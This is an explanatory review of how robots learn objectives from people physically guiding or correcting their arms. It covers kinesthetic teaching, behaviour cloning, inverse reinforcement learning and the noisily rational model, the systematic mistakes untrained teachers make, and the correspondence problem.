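# How non-expert demonstrators distort the objectives robots learn from physical guidance

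## What does a robot learn when a person guides its arm?

In learning from demonstration, a person shows a robot how to do a task instead of programming it. With a robot arm, the most direct way to show a movement is to take hold of the arm and move it, which roboticists call kinesthetic teaching. A person can also make a physical correction, which means pushing or pulling the arm during a task to change how it does the task. Both methods need little preparation, and non-experts (people with no training in robotics or in the particular robot) can use them. The robot's software then has to turn the recorded movement into behaviour the robot can produce when nobody is holding the arm. To do this, it relies on assumptions about what the teacher was trying to achieve and how faithfully the movement showed it, and these assumptions may not hold for an untrained teacher.

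*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table, past a laptop. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and not hitting anything, which leaves little attention for the laptop, and the cup passes close to it in one demonstration and well clear of it in another. The person cares about the laptop, but the recordings look just like those of someone who doesn't, so the robot later keeps the cup upright reliably but goes uncomfortably near the laptop.

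### Holding the arm

In kinesthetic teaching the motors carry the arm's weight and the person supplies the rest of the force. Tuma, Monetti and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Scalable Kinesthetic Teaching via Observer-based Hand-guiding with Active Support*, start from the standard equation of motion for an arm, which in simplified notation reads:

M(q)·q̈ + C(q, q̇)·q̇ + g(q) = τ_motor + τ_hand

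Here q is the list of joint angles, M the arm's inertia, C the effects that depend on speed, g the turning force of gravity at each joint, and the two τ terms the turning forces from the motors and from the person. In gravity compensation, the motors supply only g(q), which cancels the gravity term and leaves only the person's turning force on the right side. The arm feels weightless but keeps its inertia, so the person still has to start, steer and stop it without help from the motors. Many arms also have a spare joint that lets the elbow swing while the gripper stays still, so the teacher has to control the elbow too. According to Tuma and colleagues, most of whom work at the arm manufacturer KUKA, collecting demonstrations can take several hours, and fatigue gradually makes the demonstrations worse and less consistent. When they added motor assistance in the direction of the person's push,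 16 participants needed significantly less physical effort, which suggests how much effort gravity compensation alone leaves to the teacher.

In *DexDirect*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) fixed a handle to the wrist of a six-joint arm. Before anyone touched the arm, they measured the weight carried at its end and the friction in its joints so that the motors would cancel gravity accurately. They also set its position stiffness to zero so that the controller would never pull it back towards a reference pose. Commercial arms often have a mode like this built in. *Versatile Demonstration Interface* (2024) uses the "freedrive" mode of a UR5e arm and mentions two alternatives: impedance control, which makes the arm behave like a spring and damper, and admittance control, which converts a sensed force into a commanded motion.

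While the person moves the arm, sensors in the joints record its angles many times a second. *Collaborative Robot Learning from Demonstrations using Hidden Markov Model State Distribution* (2018) uses recordings of a two-armed Baxter robot's fourteen joint angles and the state of its grippers, taken up to 1,000 times a second. Kim and colleagues recorded arm and hand positions 200 times a second, touch 60 times and camera images 30 times, then matched the other readings to the camera's timestamps.

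Such a record shows very accurately where the arm went but measures force poorly. *A Practical Roadmap to Learning from Demonstration for Robotic Manipulators in Manufacturing* (2024) notes that the torque readings are unreliable because the person's hand is pushing on the arm while the sensors measure it. The record also doesn't include the arm's distance from the laptop. Someone has to decide that this distance matters and compute it from the joint angles and the laptop's position.

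Kinesthetic teaching is no longer the usual way to gather large robot datasets. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes collection systems that rely mostly on teleoperation, where the person moves a separate device and the robot follows. But guiding the arm itself still has advantages for beginners. Kim and colleagues compared their hand-guided system with two low-cost teleoperation systems in a study of ten people who had never tried any of the three. Participants collected 3.2 times as many successful demonstrations by holding the arm as by steering it with a tracked smartphone, and 17.2 times as many as with camera tracking alone, though they found holding the arm more physically demanding.

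### Pushing the arm

A physical correction starts from a different situation, because the robot already has a plan. The usual controller for an arm that people may touch is impedance control, which in its simplest form computes

motor torque = K·(q_planned − q) + B·(q̇_planned − q̇)

where K is the stiffness of an imaginary spring and B its damping. Suppose the arm is about to carry the coffee over the laptop and the person pushes it aside. The spring gives way under the push. When the person lets go, it pulls the arm back to the planned path, and the cup heads for the laptop again.

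Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, argue that a robot that only yields to a push and then springs back treats the push as a disturbance, when it is usually information. People push because they think the robot is doing something wrong. The robot they propose uses each push to estimate the whole path the person would have preferred, shifts its objective towards the features of that path, and replans the rest of the movement. They tested this with ten people from the University of California, Berkeley, on a seven-joint arm carrying a cup. The robot began one task by tilting the cup, another by carrying it too high, and a third by taking it over a laptop. Participants spent less effort and less time correcting the robot when it learned than when it only yielded and sprang back.

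The experimenters had chosen the right behaviour in advance and shown it to the participants. The result is therefore good evidence that a robot can learn a person's objective from pushes, but weaker evidence that it can do so when people are still working out what they want while guiding it.

A correction also needs a fuller record than a demonstration does. *Physical AI* recommends that logs of human intervention record the robot's proposed action separately from the action it executed. Without the proposed action, no one can tell what the person was objecting to.

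### Three things to do with a recording

The simplest use of a recorded demonstration is to play it back. Industrial robots worked this way in the 1960s, and current software still offers the option. *Ark* (Dierking, Mower and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework in which a person guides an arm through a task and the system either repeats the movement exactly or passes the data on for training. Replay is also useful when the aim is training, because the robot can repeat the task without a person standing in the camera's view or adding the force of their hand to the sensor readings. But replay does not generalise. If the laptop moves ten centimetres, the robot still moves the cup along the old path, including any wobble the teacher introduced.

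The recording can instead train a policy, a rule by which the robot chooses its next movement from what it senses. Behaviour cloning does this by treating the recording as examples of what the teacher did in each situation. It adjusts the policy π to make the recorded actions a as probable as possible in the situations s where they occurred. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) formulates this as minimising the average of −log π(a | s) over the data, usually with a penalty on complicated policies. Kim and colleagues trained a policy on their hand-guided demonstrations, and it picked up and placed a cube in 90% of attempts. Unlike a replay, a cloned policy can respond to a cup that starts somewhere new.

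The remaining use of the guidance is to infer what the teacher wanted. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, which scores movements, from the behaviour of someone it assumes is pursuing a high score. The robot then plans its own movements to score well. The main attraction, according to Losey and colleagues, is that the robot can apply a correction elsewhere. If a person corrects it to stay closer to one table, it will also stay closer to a second table further along. However, it will also apply anything it wrongly learned about the first table to the second.

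### The objective inside a cloned policy

It can look as though only inverse reinforcement learning involves an objective, and that a cloned policy just copies. The mathematics doesn't support so sharp a line. Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, show how to take a cloned policy and compute a reward for which that policy is already optimal. Up to a term that does not affect which policy is best, the reward for an action is

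r(s, a) = α·log( q(a | s) / p(a | s) )

where q is the cloned policy, p is a starting policy from before training, and α is a positive constant. Actions that training made more likely get a positive reward, and those it made less likely get a negative one. In situations the demonstrations never reached, a well-behaved policy falls back on p and the reward is zero.

Suppose the cup can pass the laptop on the near side or the far side, and the starting policy gives each a probability of 0.5. The teacher takes the near side nine times in ten because the far side is an awkward reach, so the cloned policy gives the near side a probability of 0.9 and the far side 0.1. With α = 1, the implied reward is log(0.9/0.5), about +0.59, for the near side and log(0.1/0.5), about −1.61, for the far side. The teacher doesn't care which side the cup passes on, but the policy behaves exactly as it would if the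 near side were worth 2.2 points more.

Here, an "optimal" policy is one that maximises reward minus a penalty for straying from p. Infinitely many other rewards would produce the same policy, so we can't conclude that cloning discovers what the teacher wanted or that the robot has a stored goal. But the robot's pattern of choices amounts to a preference, which engineers can extract and build on. Watson and colleagues do this deliberately, training the policy further on its own implied reward. If the near-side habit is in the data, the further training is likely to keep it.

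### Writing the objective down

In inverse reinforcement learning the objective is explicit from the start. The designer picks features, measurable aspects of a movement such as how upright the cup stays or how far it keeps from the laptop. These features may be written by hand, learned from data or, as Merker and colleagues note, proposed by a language model. The reward of a movement is then a weighted sum:

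R = θ·Φ

Φ is the list of feature values for the whole movement, and θ is the list of weights the robot learns, one per feature. Some researchers write the same objective as a cost to minimize, which only flips the sign.

The coffee can follow two paths, each scored from 0 (bad) to 1 (good) on uprightness and clearance from the laptop. A person gives uprightness a weight of 3 and clearance a weight of 2.

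| Path | Uprightness | Laptop clearance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the laptop | 0.9 | 0.8 | 3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.3 |
| Over the laptop | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.3 = 3.3 |

A perfect teacher would always go around. Real ones slip, so the robot needs a model of imperfect choice, and almost all the work in this area uses the noisily rational model, also called the Boltzmann model:

P(movement) ∝ exp(β·R)

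The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each exponential by the sum of the exponentials for all possible movements gives the probabilities. In this model, people choose better movements exponentially more often than worse ones, and the rationality parameter β sets how reliably they do so. With only two paths, the chance of going around is 1 / (1 + exp(−β × 1)), because the rewards differ by 1. That chance is 50% at β = 0, where the reward has no influence, 73% at β = 1, and over 99% at β = 5. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person with β = 0 as acting at random and one with infinite β as perfectly optimal.

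Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives this formula from two requirements. Better options must get higher probability, and the odds between two options must depend only on the difference in their values, regardless of the other options available. With three or more options, only the exponential form satisfies both. Pitis offers this as an account of how an artificial agent should choose, and explicitly not as a description of people, so it gives no reason to expect a person guiding a robot arm to follow the formula.

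The second requirement is known to go wrong when the options include many near-copies of one another, because each copy gets its own share of the probability. Adding nine more paths over the laptop, each a few millimetres from the first and equally good, lowers the predicted chance of going around from 73% to 21% at β = 1, although nothing about the person has changed. An arm moving through continuous space always has near-copies available, so the predictions depend partly on how the designer lists or samples the possible movements.

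β itself is slippery. Doubling every weight and halving β leaves all the probabilities the same, so choices reveal only the product of the two, and Pitis concludes that talk of the "right" β is empty until someone fixes the scale of the reward. In practice designers usually choose a value by hand. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that most current Bayesian methods, which keep a probability for each candidate reward, require this, and that a poor choice can bias or weaken what the robot learns.

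### From movements back to weights

The noisily rational model predicts a person's movements from weights that describe what they want. Inverse reinforcement learning works in the other direction, searching for the weights that would have made the recorded demonstrations most likely. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) gave the method its standard form in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm starts with a guess at the weights, works out which movements the model predicts, and averages the features of those movements. It then raises the weight of any feature the demonstrations have more of on average, lowers the weight of any they have less of, and repeats the process until the two averages match.

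If the person went around the laptop in nine of ten demonstrations, the average clearance in the data is 0.75. With a clearance weight of 2 and β = 1, the model predicts that the person will go around only 73% of the time, for an average clearance of about 0.67, so the weight should rise. The two averages match at a weight of about 4.4. A designer who had assumed β = 5 would get a weight of 0.9 from the same demonstrations, because a reliable teacher needs only a slight preference to choose the better path nine times in ten. If the person had gone around all ten times, no finite weight would be high enough, so practical methods include something that limits the weights. The uprightness weight could be anything, because both paths score 0.9 on uprightness and the choice between them gives no information about it.

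That last problem is general. Ziebart and colleagues call recovering someone's exact weights an ill-posed problem, since many sets of weights, including all zeros, make the same behaviour optimal. The method does guarantee that once the averages match, the robot will do as well as the demonstrator, whatever the demonstrator's true weights, provided the true reward is a weighted sum of the same features. This is reassuring when the demonstrator is skilled, but when the demonstrator is unskilled it means only that the robot will do about as well as the demonstrations.

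Ziebart and colleagues originally tested the method on skilled people, learning road preferences from over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. They then predicted routes for trips left out of the training data. The predicted routes shared 79% of their distance with the real ones, compared with 72% for a prediction that simply took the fastest route. Taxi drivers already know their city and how to handle a car, while someone guiding a robot arm for the first time is much less prepared to give a good demonstration.

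### What the model takes for granted about the teacher

The method relies on at least four assumptions that an untrained teacher can easily break.

The formula assumes that a teacher's errors are random, so that more demonstrations gradually average them out. But a person who stands to the left of the table and always drags the cup a little towards their own body makes the same error every time, and more demonstrations then make the robot more certain of a preference the person doesn't have. If teachers tire as Tuma and colleagues describe, their reliability also changes over time. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), on human feedback for language models, notes that standard practice fixes one β for all the feedback, and proposes varying it with the expected reliability of each judgement.

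The method also assumes that the designer's list of features includes everything the person cares about. A robot's hypothesis space is the set of objectives it can represent. If laptop clearance is missing from the features, no choice of weights can express it. The search will still return the best objective in the hypothesis space, even though every objective there is wrong.

Multiplying the whole reward by a single β assumes that the teacher attends equally well to every feature. Merker and colleagues identify this as the assumption that fails in the coffee example. The person was careful about the cup's tilt but careless about the laptop, and a robot using one β for both features infers a low weight for the laptop from that carelessness. They instead give each feature its own β. When a feature's β is close to zero, the demonstrations are about equally likely under any weight for that feature,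 so they cannot reveal the true one.

Finally, the sum that turns exponentials into probabilities covers all the movements the person might have made, and the designer chooses which movements to include. Ziebart and colleagues restricted theirs to a fixed class of reasonably good routes, mainly to save computation, and any taxi could have driven them. But a person guiding an arm cannot produce every movement the motors can. Tuma and colleagues observe, for example, that fast, agile motions are very difficult to demonstrate under gravity compensation alone. If the robot counts those motions among the options, it treats a slow demonstration as a choice to go slowly, and it may learn to value slowness when the person just couldn't push the arm any faster.

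## What mistakes do untrained people make when they guide a robot?

People often make systematic mistakes when they guide a robot arm, while the noisily rational model assumes random ones. The mistakes usually have a cause, such as an awkward grip, forgetting about the arm's elbow, or a wrong idea about what the robot can sense, and the same mistake is likely to recur in the next demonstration unless the cause is gone.

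### Kinds of mistake

In the 1990s, the roboticist Michael Kaiser and colleagues classified teaching errors in a scheme that recent studies still cite. *Quantifying Demonstration Quality for Robot Learning and Generalization* (Sakr, Li and colleagues, 2022) summarises unnecessary actions as those that contribute nothing to the goal, and incorrect actions as those that make the demonstration less useful. Kaiser's group also described "unmotivated" actions, which the person makes in response to something the robot has no sensor for.

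All of these could happen while someone teaches the arm to carry coffee. A person who stops halfway across the table to change their grip adds an unnecessary action. The stop doesn't spill the coffee, but a robot that copies the movement will stop there too. Tipping the cup while steering around the laptop is an incorrect action. If the person slows down because they can see that the cup is full to the brim, and the robot records only its joint angles, the recording won't show why they slowed down.

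Incorrect actions are hard to identify after a demonstration. Sakr and colleagues mention a metric that flags unnecessary actions and leaves the experimenter to decide whether to keep them, but Kaiser's group had trouble telling incorrect actions from correct ones. A detour around a laptop can have exactly the same shape as one caused by a tired shoulder. Telling them apart requires knowing what the person wanted, which is what the robot is trying to learn.

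Sakr and colleagues suggest avoiding unmotivated actions by recording demonstrations from the robot's own body, as kinesthetic teaching does. This only partly solves the problem because, although the joints measure the movement directly, the person still uses their own eyes and ears to decide how to move.

Some mistakes put the robot at risk. When Fischer and colleagues compared several ways of teaching a robot, users commonly squeezed the gripper's fingers too hard, made the arm collide with itself, or moved it into a singularity. The fingers make a convenient handle because they are right next to the cup, and a person watching the cup may not notice the forearm folding into the robot's base.

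A singularity is a position in which the arm's joints line up so that its hand can no longer move in some direction, however the joints turn. The simplest example is a fully stretched arm. Take an arm with two links of equal length L, and let φ be the bend at the elbow, with zero meaning straight. The distance r from shoulder to hand, and the speed at which it changes, are

r = 2L·cos(φ/2)

ṙ = −L·sin(φ/2)·φ̇

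As the arm straightens, sin(φ/2) shrinks towards zero, so the elbow has to turn faster to move the hand at the same speed. With links 40 cm long, drawing the cup straight back at 10 cm per second requires an elbow speed of about 20 degrees per second when the elbow is bent at 90 degrees. The required speed rises to 164 degrees per second at a bend of 10 degrees and about 820 at 2 degrees, and when the arm is completely straight, no elbow speed can produce the motion.

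An untrained person guiding a robot to the far side of a table will tend to stretch its arm out, because that is how people reach. They may notice only that the arm feels oddly stiff in one direction. The stretched arm can also cause problems later, when software converts the recorded path of the robot's hand into joint movements and gets speeds the motors cannot produce. Sakr and colleagues guarded against this in their own system by modifying the calculation to allow small errors in the hand's path, which keeps the joint speeds manageable.

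According to Sakr and colleagues, Fischer's group did not study how these errors affect what a robot learns. They may distort the learned objective less than subtler mistakes do, because a teacher has an obvious reason to start again when the arm hits itself or locks up, but not when it drifts a little too close to the laptop.

A set of demonstrations can also fail even when every movement in it is fine. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, take two such problems from an earlier survey. A person may leave out situations the robot will have to deal with, for instance by always starting with the cup in the same place. The demonstrations may also be ambiguous, which Sakr and colleagues take to mean that they add little or no new information, often because they are so alike. The earlier survey also lists demonstrations that don't achieve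 the task.

Sakr and colleagues point out that a person who misunderstands how the robot learns may make the same error every time, so consistency doesn't necessarily mean good teaching. Other mistakes can be seen in a single recording. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), replaying a recording failed more often when the person had hesitated too much, kept reorienting the gripper or left out the last steps of the task.

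### Five sessions with Pepper

These classifications describe the mistakes people can make, but not how often they make them or whether they stop making them with practice. Aliasghari and colleagues (2024) studied beginners who taught a robot repeatedly without any training. Twenty-eight students at the University of Waterloo each came in five times to teach Pepper, a humanoid robot, by moving its left arm, which had five main joints and held a sponge.

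In every session, participants did the same four cleaning tasks in the same order. They first cleared small items such as paper clips from a board on a table, then repeated the task over a larger area. Next they wiped marker patterns off a whiteboard, again with a larger area the second time. The robot, Pepper, gave the instructions and warned people not to overstretch its arm or knock it against its body. The experimenter watched from the next room through a one-way mirror and gave no advice on technique.

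To measure success, a researcher viewed unlabeled photographs of the boards in random order and estimated how much of each area the person had cleaned. A second researcher rated a quarter of the photographs and agreed closely. Average success across the four tasks rose from 78.5% in the first session to 89.7% in the third and 91.2% in the fifth, so most of the improvement came early. People also used more of the arm's range over time. In the first table task, they turned one of the elbow joints through an average of 41 degrees in the first session and 66 degrees in the third.

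Participants' teaching times also fell over the five sessions, steadily for the table tasks and mainly after the first session for the whiteboard tasks. Eye-tracking glasses showed that people spent a smaller share of their time looking at the robot's hand as they gained experience. But after controlling for practice, looking at the hand more was associated with greater success, so it is not simply a sign of poor teaching.

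After each session, participants rated their workload on six scales. Only ratings of effort fell significantly with practice, while those of physical and mental demand did not, which suggests that people became better at moving the arm without finding it much less demanding.

The averages hide large differences between people. Aliasghari and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to group people with similar scores for success in the two table tasks, and settled on three groups.

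| Group | People | Success in the table tasks | How they held the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| High achievers | 9 | Averaged at least 80% in every session | Changed their grip most often, and held the upper arm more over time |
| Improving | 15 | Started lower, but each reached at least 87.5% in a later session | Increasingly used both hands and held the upper arm |
| Low achievers | 4 | Never averaged above 67.5% in any session | Mostly used one hand and barely touched the upper arm |

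The algorithm sorted people by success, so the groups necessarily differ in success. The column showing how people held the arm is more interesting because the algorithm didn't use that information. Someone who holds only the robot's hand can pull it to a place but has little control over how the rest of the arm gets there. Putting a second hand on the upper arm lets them steer the elbow too. In the study's statistical model, using both hands was associated with more successful but slightly longer demonstrations.

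Two-handed guiding may not cause the success, because people who were already learning to handle the arm well may have felt freer to experiment with it. There were also only four low achievers, too few to say much about, and the researchers left them out of the detailed analysis of hand placement. Sakr and colleagues found a similar split between fast and slow adapters, but no group that failed to improve.

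The study's main limitation is that Pepper did not learn anything. At the end of each session it cleaned a table "by itself", but the experimenter had chosen one of three prerecorded movements to match how well the person had taught. A few participants said afterwards that they had been suspicious. The results therefore measure how well people moved the arm, and they can't show whether a policy trained on the later demonstrations would have been better.

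The success score understates this gap because it measures only how much of the board ended up clean, not how the sponge got there. A participant who cleared every paper clip with a dozen wasted strokes would score 100%, even though those strokes are unnecessary actions in Kaiser's classification and a robot trained on them could learn to make them.

### Where teachers look

An earlier eye-tracking experiment had led Aliasghari and colleagues to expect that people would look at the robot's hand less with practice. In that experiment, reported in *Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning* (2019), Saran, Thomaz and colleagues recruited ten people who had operated or worked with a robot arm and ten who had never operated a robot. Each person guided a seven-joint arm through pouring pasta from cups into bowls and placing a ladle on a table, and also did both tasks by hand in front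 of the robot's camera.

Both novices and experts looked mostly at the objects that mattered to the task, but when they guided the arm, they also kept glancing at the gripper. In the pouring task, participants made 12 times as many gaze shifts between objects when guiding the arm as when pouring by hand. This is partly because guided demonstrations took longer, between two and seven minutes compared with at most about 25 seconds by hand.

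On average, novices looked at the gripper for longer than experts did, but the difference was not statistically significant in either task (p = 0.813 for pouring and 0.178 for placing). Tracking problems had left seven to nine people in each group. Saran and colleagues plausibly suggest that the novices were struggling to move the arm. The Pepper study gives better evidence that watching the robot's hand is partly a beginner's habit, because it followed the same people as they gained experience.

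The ladle task shows how much tracking a person's gaze can add to a recording of the arm. Saran and colleagues asked people to put the ladle either to the left of a plate or to the right of a bowl. Both instructions led to roughly the same spot, in the gap between the plate and the bowl. A robot that records only where the ladle ended up cannot determine which instruction the person was following, so it has no way to work out where the ladle should go when someone moves the plate.

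The participants' gaze did distinguish the two. People tended to look longer at the object named in their instruction, and the difference was significant for novices guiding the arm. Saran and colleagues added looking times to an inverse reinforcement learning method and tested it in simulation on 100 arrangements of the plate and bowl. After five guided demonstrations, this reduced the reward lost, as measured by the true objective, by about 54% on average. It was a small proof of concept for one kind of ambiguity, but it means that novices' gaze provided useful information about their goal that the joint sensors could not record.

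### What teachers assume about the robot

When people explain a task to another person, they leave out a lot because the listener can see the same surroundings and guess what the task is for. A robot often can't, and a teacher who doesn't realise this has no reason to demonstrate the task differently.

Sena and Howard build this into a model of teaching. A teacher cannot inspect everything the robot has learned and has to estimate it from the few attempts they watch. In simplified notation:

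estimate = ω(attempts watched, prior beliefs)

next demonstration = Ω(estimate, intended task, earlier demonstrations, prior beliefs)

The function ω describes how the teacher interprets the robot's attempts, and Ω describes how they choose what to show it next. Both depend on the teacher's prior beliefs, so one wrong belief can distort both the interpretation and the choice. Suppose the robot carries the coffee well clear of the laptop only because the cup started on the other side of the table. A teacher who believes the robot has noticed the laptop will take this as a success and move on to something else without giving the demonstration the robot needed.

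Even professionals can easily assume that a robot sees what they see. *Human-Robot-Communication and Machine Learning* (Klingspor, Demiris and Kaiser, 1997) describes a mobile robot that sensed its surroundings with sonar. A person might describe a doorway by the corners of its door posts, but sonar detects such corners badly because the echo comes back from only one of the two walls that meet there. If a developer defined "going through a door" in terms of those corners, the robot would rarely recognise that it had gone through one. A person who steers the coffee around a laptop similarly relies on the robot to see the laptop.

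Teachers may also act as though the robot already knows the goal. One of the low achievers in the Pepper study gave spoken instructions while guiding the arm in the first three sessions. The robot stored only joint positions from each demonstration, taken ten times a second, so it kept none of what the person said. We can't be sure what this person believed, and they may just have been thinking aloud, but speech is an obvious way to tell a learner which parts of a movement matter.

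Untrained people also expect the robot to overlook small slips, as a sensible apprentice would. Klingspor and colleagues report an experiment in which a person guided a gripper to press on a workpiece with a constant force of 10 newtons. The controller trained on the recording pressed with about 9 newtons, an error they attribute to the imperfect demonstration. Nothing in the training data identified 10 newtons as the target, so the controller needed further training to correct the error.

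According to Kaiser, Klingspor and Friedrich in *Human-Agent Interaction and Machine Learning*, detailed instruction works only if the teacher knows which actions the learner can take and gives advice in those terms, or if the learner can translate the advice into its own actions. The teacher also needs to know the learner's limits, because demonstrating more precision than the robot can reach is pointless. Someone holding a robot arm for the first time is unlikely to know either its actions or its limits, so the robot has to do the translating.

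Researchers are not certain how common these beliefs are among untrained teachers, and have mostly inferred them from people's errors instead of asking people what they thought the robot knew. Sena and Howard mention an earlier comparison of three learning methods on a sweeping task, in which participants often said they needed a better idea of what the robot was "thinking". These comments show that participants wanted more information about the robot, but not what they assumed without it. *Learning from Demonstrations* (Gietl, 2025) still identifies a gap in research on how human instructors perceive their robot students.

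### Changing what teachers know

If wrong beliefs about the robot cause bad demonstrations, correcting those beliefs should improve the demonstrations. Sena and Howard tested this in two experiments, with 30 and 36 participants. They measured teaching efficiency, defined as how much of the whole task the robot can handle after training, divided by the number of demonstrations given. Participants who received evaluation and feedback based on the model improved on the efficiency of unguided teaching by roughly 169% to 180%.

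If an unguided teacher gives ten demonstrations and the robot can then handle half of all starting positions, each demonstration has added an average of 5 percentage points. A 180% improvement would raise that to 14. An effect this large suggests that much of what looks like poor ability in novices is a lack of information. However, people can use feedback about results to decide where to demonstrate next without understanding how the robot learns, so the experiments don't show whether teachers gained that understanding or only learned where to demonstrate.

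*Understanding and Quantifying Human Factors in Programming from Demonstration* (Mehak, Jain and colleagues, 2023) proposes a study that would test more directly how understanding the robot affects people's teaching. Participants would guide an industrial arm to place one object at a target and send another down a slide. Some would get only general instructions, while others would also be told how the robot learns from demonstrations. The researchers plan to compare teaching quality and workload, using questionnaires, body movement and pupil size. The paper has no results yet.

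A robot's behaviour can also shape what people believe about it. *RoboTeach* (Kassem, Gietl and colleagues, 2025) examines how a robot's existing skill and speed of learning affect people who are teaching it to place objects. This also matters for interpreting the Pepper study, whose participants watched a robot that seemed to improve when they taught well. They may have adjusted their teaching in response, even though the robot was not actually learning.

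### Who counts as a non-expert?

These findings are all meant to describe untrained people, but researchers define the term differently. In *Robot Learning from Human Teachers*, Chernova and Thomaz describe the typical non-expert as an expert in the task but not in robotics. Sena and Howard define novices as people with no relevant technical background. Saran and colleagues classed people as novices if they had never operated a robot, and their experts included anyone who had worked with a robot arm.

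Aliasghari and colleagues excluded roboticists and researchers in human-robot interaction, but seven of their 28 non-experts had programmed a robot, mostly in high school. Three of those seven were high achievers, four were in the improving group and none were low achievers. This could easily be luck, so it doesn't show that a little programming experience protects people from failing. There were only four low achievers, and four people picked at random from the 28 would all lack that experience about 29% of the time.

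Sakr and colleagues doubt that stated experience is a good guide to the quality of a person's demonstrations. Their 27 participants ranged from complete beginners to people with six or more years in robotics, and the researchers judged each person's demonstrations by how well a robot performed after learning from them. This is a sensible way to grade demonstrations, but it is less useful for deciding in advance whom a robot can learn from, because someone has to train and test the robot first.

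A bigger problem may be that the participants are so alike. The average age was 22 in Sakr's study and 21.5 in the Pepper study, whose participants were all university students. Aliasghari and colleagues acknowledge that students may be unusually comfortable with technology, which could explain why so few of them were low achievers. We also can't learn much from these samples about people with a weak grip or a short reach. If good teaching depends on holding a heavy arm in two places at once, those people could have trouble even if they understand the robot well.

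Nearly everyone knows how to wipe a table or press a button, so experiments that use these tasks mainly test whether people can handle the arm, and show much less about what happens when the task itself is hard. In a simulated task described by Klingspor and colleagues, people tried to balance a pole on a moving cart and bring both to rest at a target position. They could keep the pole up, but they never managed to bring it and the cart to rest at the target. Programs trained on their demonstrations performed poorly, while programs trained on simple rule-based controllers that only roughly worked did well.

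## Does moving the robot directly solve the correspondence problem?

When a robot learns from a person's movements, those movements have to be translated into ones the robot's body can make. Chrystopher Nehaniv and Kerstin Dautenhahn named this the correspondence problem. Guiding the arm by hand removes most of the translation that software would otherwise do, because the recording already consists of the robot's own joint angles. But the person now has to do some of the translating, by working out how to make an unfamiliar arm do what they could easily do with their own. Their reach, strength, grip and position affect the recording, and the robot may treat those effects as part of the task.

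### Two mappings

Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn (2007), in *Correspondence Mapping Induced State and Action Metrics for Robotic Imitation*, describe the problem for bodies that differ in their joints, proportions and limits. They write the demonstrator's posture as a list of joint angles S and translate it with a table of weights C, called a correspondence matrix:

target posture = S × C

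Each weight sets how much one joint of the demonstrator affects one joint of the imitator. The imitator then moves to minimize the total difference between its joint angles and the target. In one simulation, a human figure with three segments in each limb controlled a robot dog with two segments in each leg, so the researchers matched the first two segments and left out the third. If each segment had a single angle, a human arm at 30, 40 and 20 degrees would give the dog's leg a target of 30 and 40 degrees, and the third angle would be ignored.

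The right weights also depend on the task. A dolphin imitating a person may use its mouth when the person grasps something with a hand, but its tail when the person throws a ball with both arms.

Argall, Chernova and colleagues (2009), in *A Survey of Robot Learning from Demonstration*, split the translation into two steps. The record mapping, R, goes from what the teacher does and senses to what the recording contains. The embodiment mapping, E, goes from the recording to what the robot can sense and do. In simplified notation:

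training data = E(R(what the teacher did and sensed))

*A Modular Approach to the Embodiment of Hand Motions from Human Demonstrations* (2022) describes a system that needs both R and E. Motion capture tracks a person's hand, R infers the hand's posture from the tracking data, and E converts that posture into one for a robot hand with different joints. Either step can introduce errors. According to *Human-to-Robot Interaction* (2026), the correspondence problem is especially severe when robots learn from videos of people, because both the bodies and the images differ.

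In kinesthetic teaching, the joints that make the movement also measure it, so the record mapping (R) and the embodiment mapping (E) both appear to leave the data unchanged. *Interactive Disambiguation for Behavior Tree Execution* (2022) concludes that the method doesn't suffer from the correspondence problem. Chernova and Thomaz more cautiously call the problem "largely eliminated". Calinon (2019) makes the weakest claim, which fits the evidence best. He says only that guidance simplifies the problem, because the person still isn't carrying out the task with their own body and can control only a limited number of the robot's joints.

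*Characterizing Input Methods for Human-to-robot Demonstrations* (Praveena, Subramani and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between plausible demonstrations, whose basic strategy suits the robot's abilities, and feasible ones, whose exact movement the robot can execute. Rolling a block over between the fingertips is implausible for a two-fingered gripper. Turning it with a twist of the wrist is plausible, but may still be infeasible if the arm would hit something on the way. When a person physically guides the robot, the recorded demonstration is both plausible and feasible because the robot has already made the movement. However, a policy trained on feasible demonstrations can still generate movements that the robot can't execute.

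R and E both start from what the teacher did, which may not be what the teacher wanted to do. Dragan and Srinivasa point out in *Learning to Provide Better Examples for Our Robots* that direct control filters out movements the robot can't make, but can stop people from giving the example they intended. In their pilot study, five people had three minutes to steer a simulated arm to an object and grasp it, using a phone as a joystick. Only one succeeded, and all five ran into the arm's joint limits. Holding an arm is much easier than steering it with a phone, so the success rate is weak evidence about kinesthetic teaching. But a person guiding an arm by hand can hit the same limits, settle for a different path, and leave a recording that looks valid.

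### Reach and strength

A robot can learn to pass on the near side of the laptop whether its teacher can't reach the far side or just finds it awkward to reach. If the far route passes 75 cm from the person's edge of the table and they can comfortably push the arm only 60 cm away, they will always take the near side. The UR5 arm that Praveena and colleagues used has a working radius of 85 cm and could take either route from a base near the person, but its joint angles would not show that the far side was out of the teacher's reach.

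A teacher's limited strength can also distort what the robot learns. *Interactive Disambiguation for Behavior Tree Execution* identifies the main drawback of kinesthetic teaching as the limit on how many joints and how much mass a person can move. A teacher who finds the arm heavy may carry the cup low and take a shorter path, and the robot may then learn that the cup should stay low.

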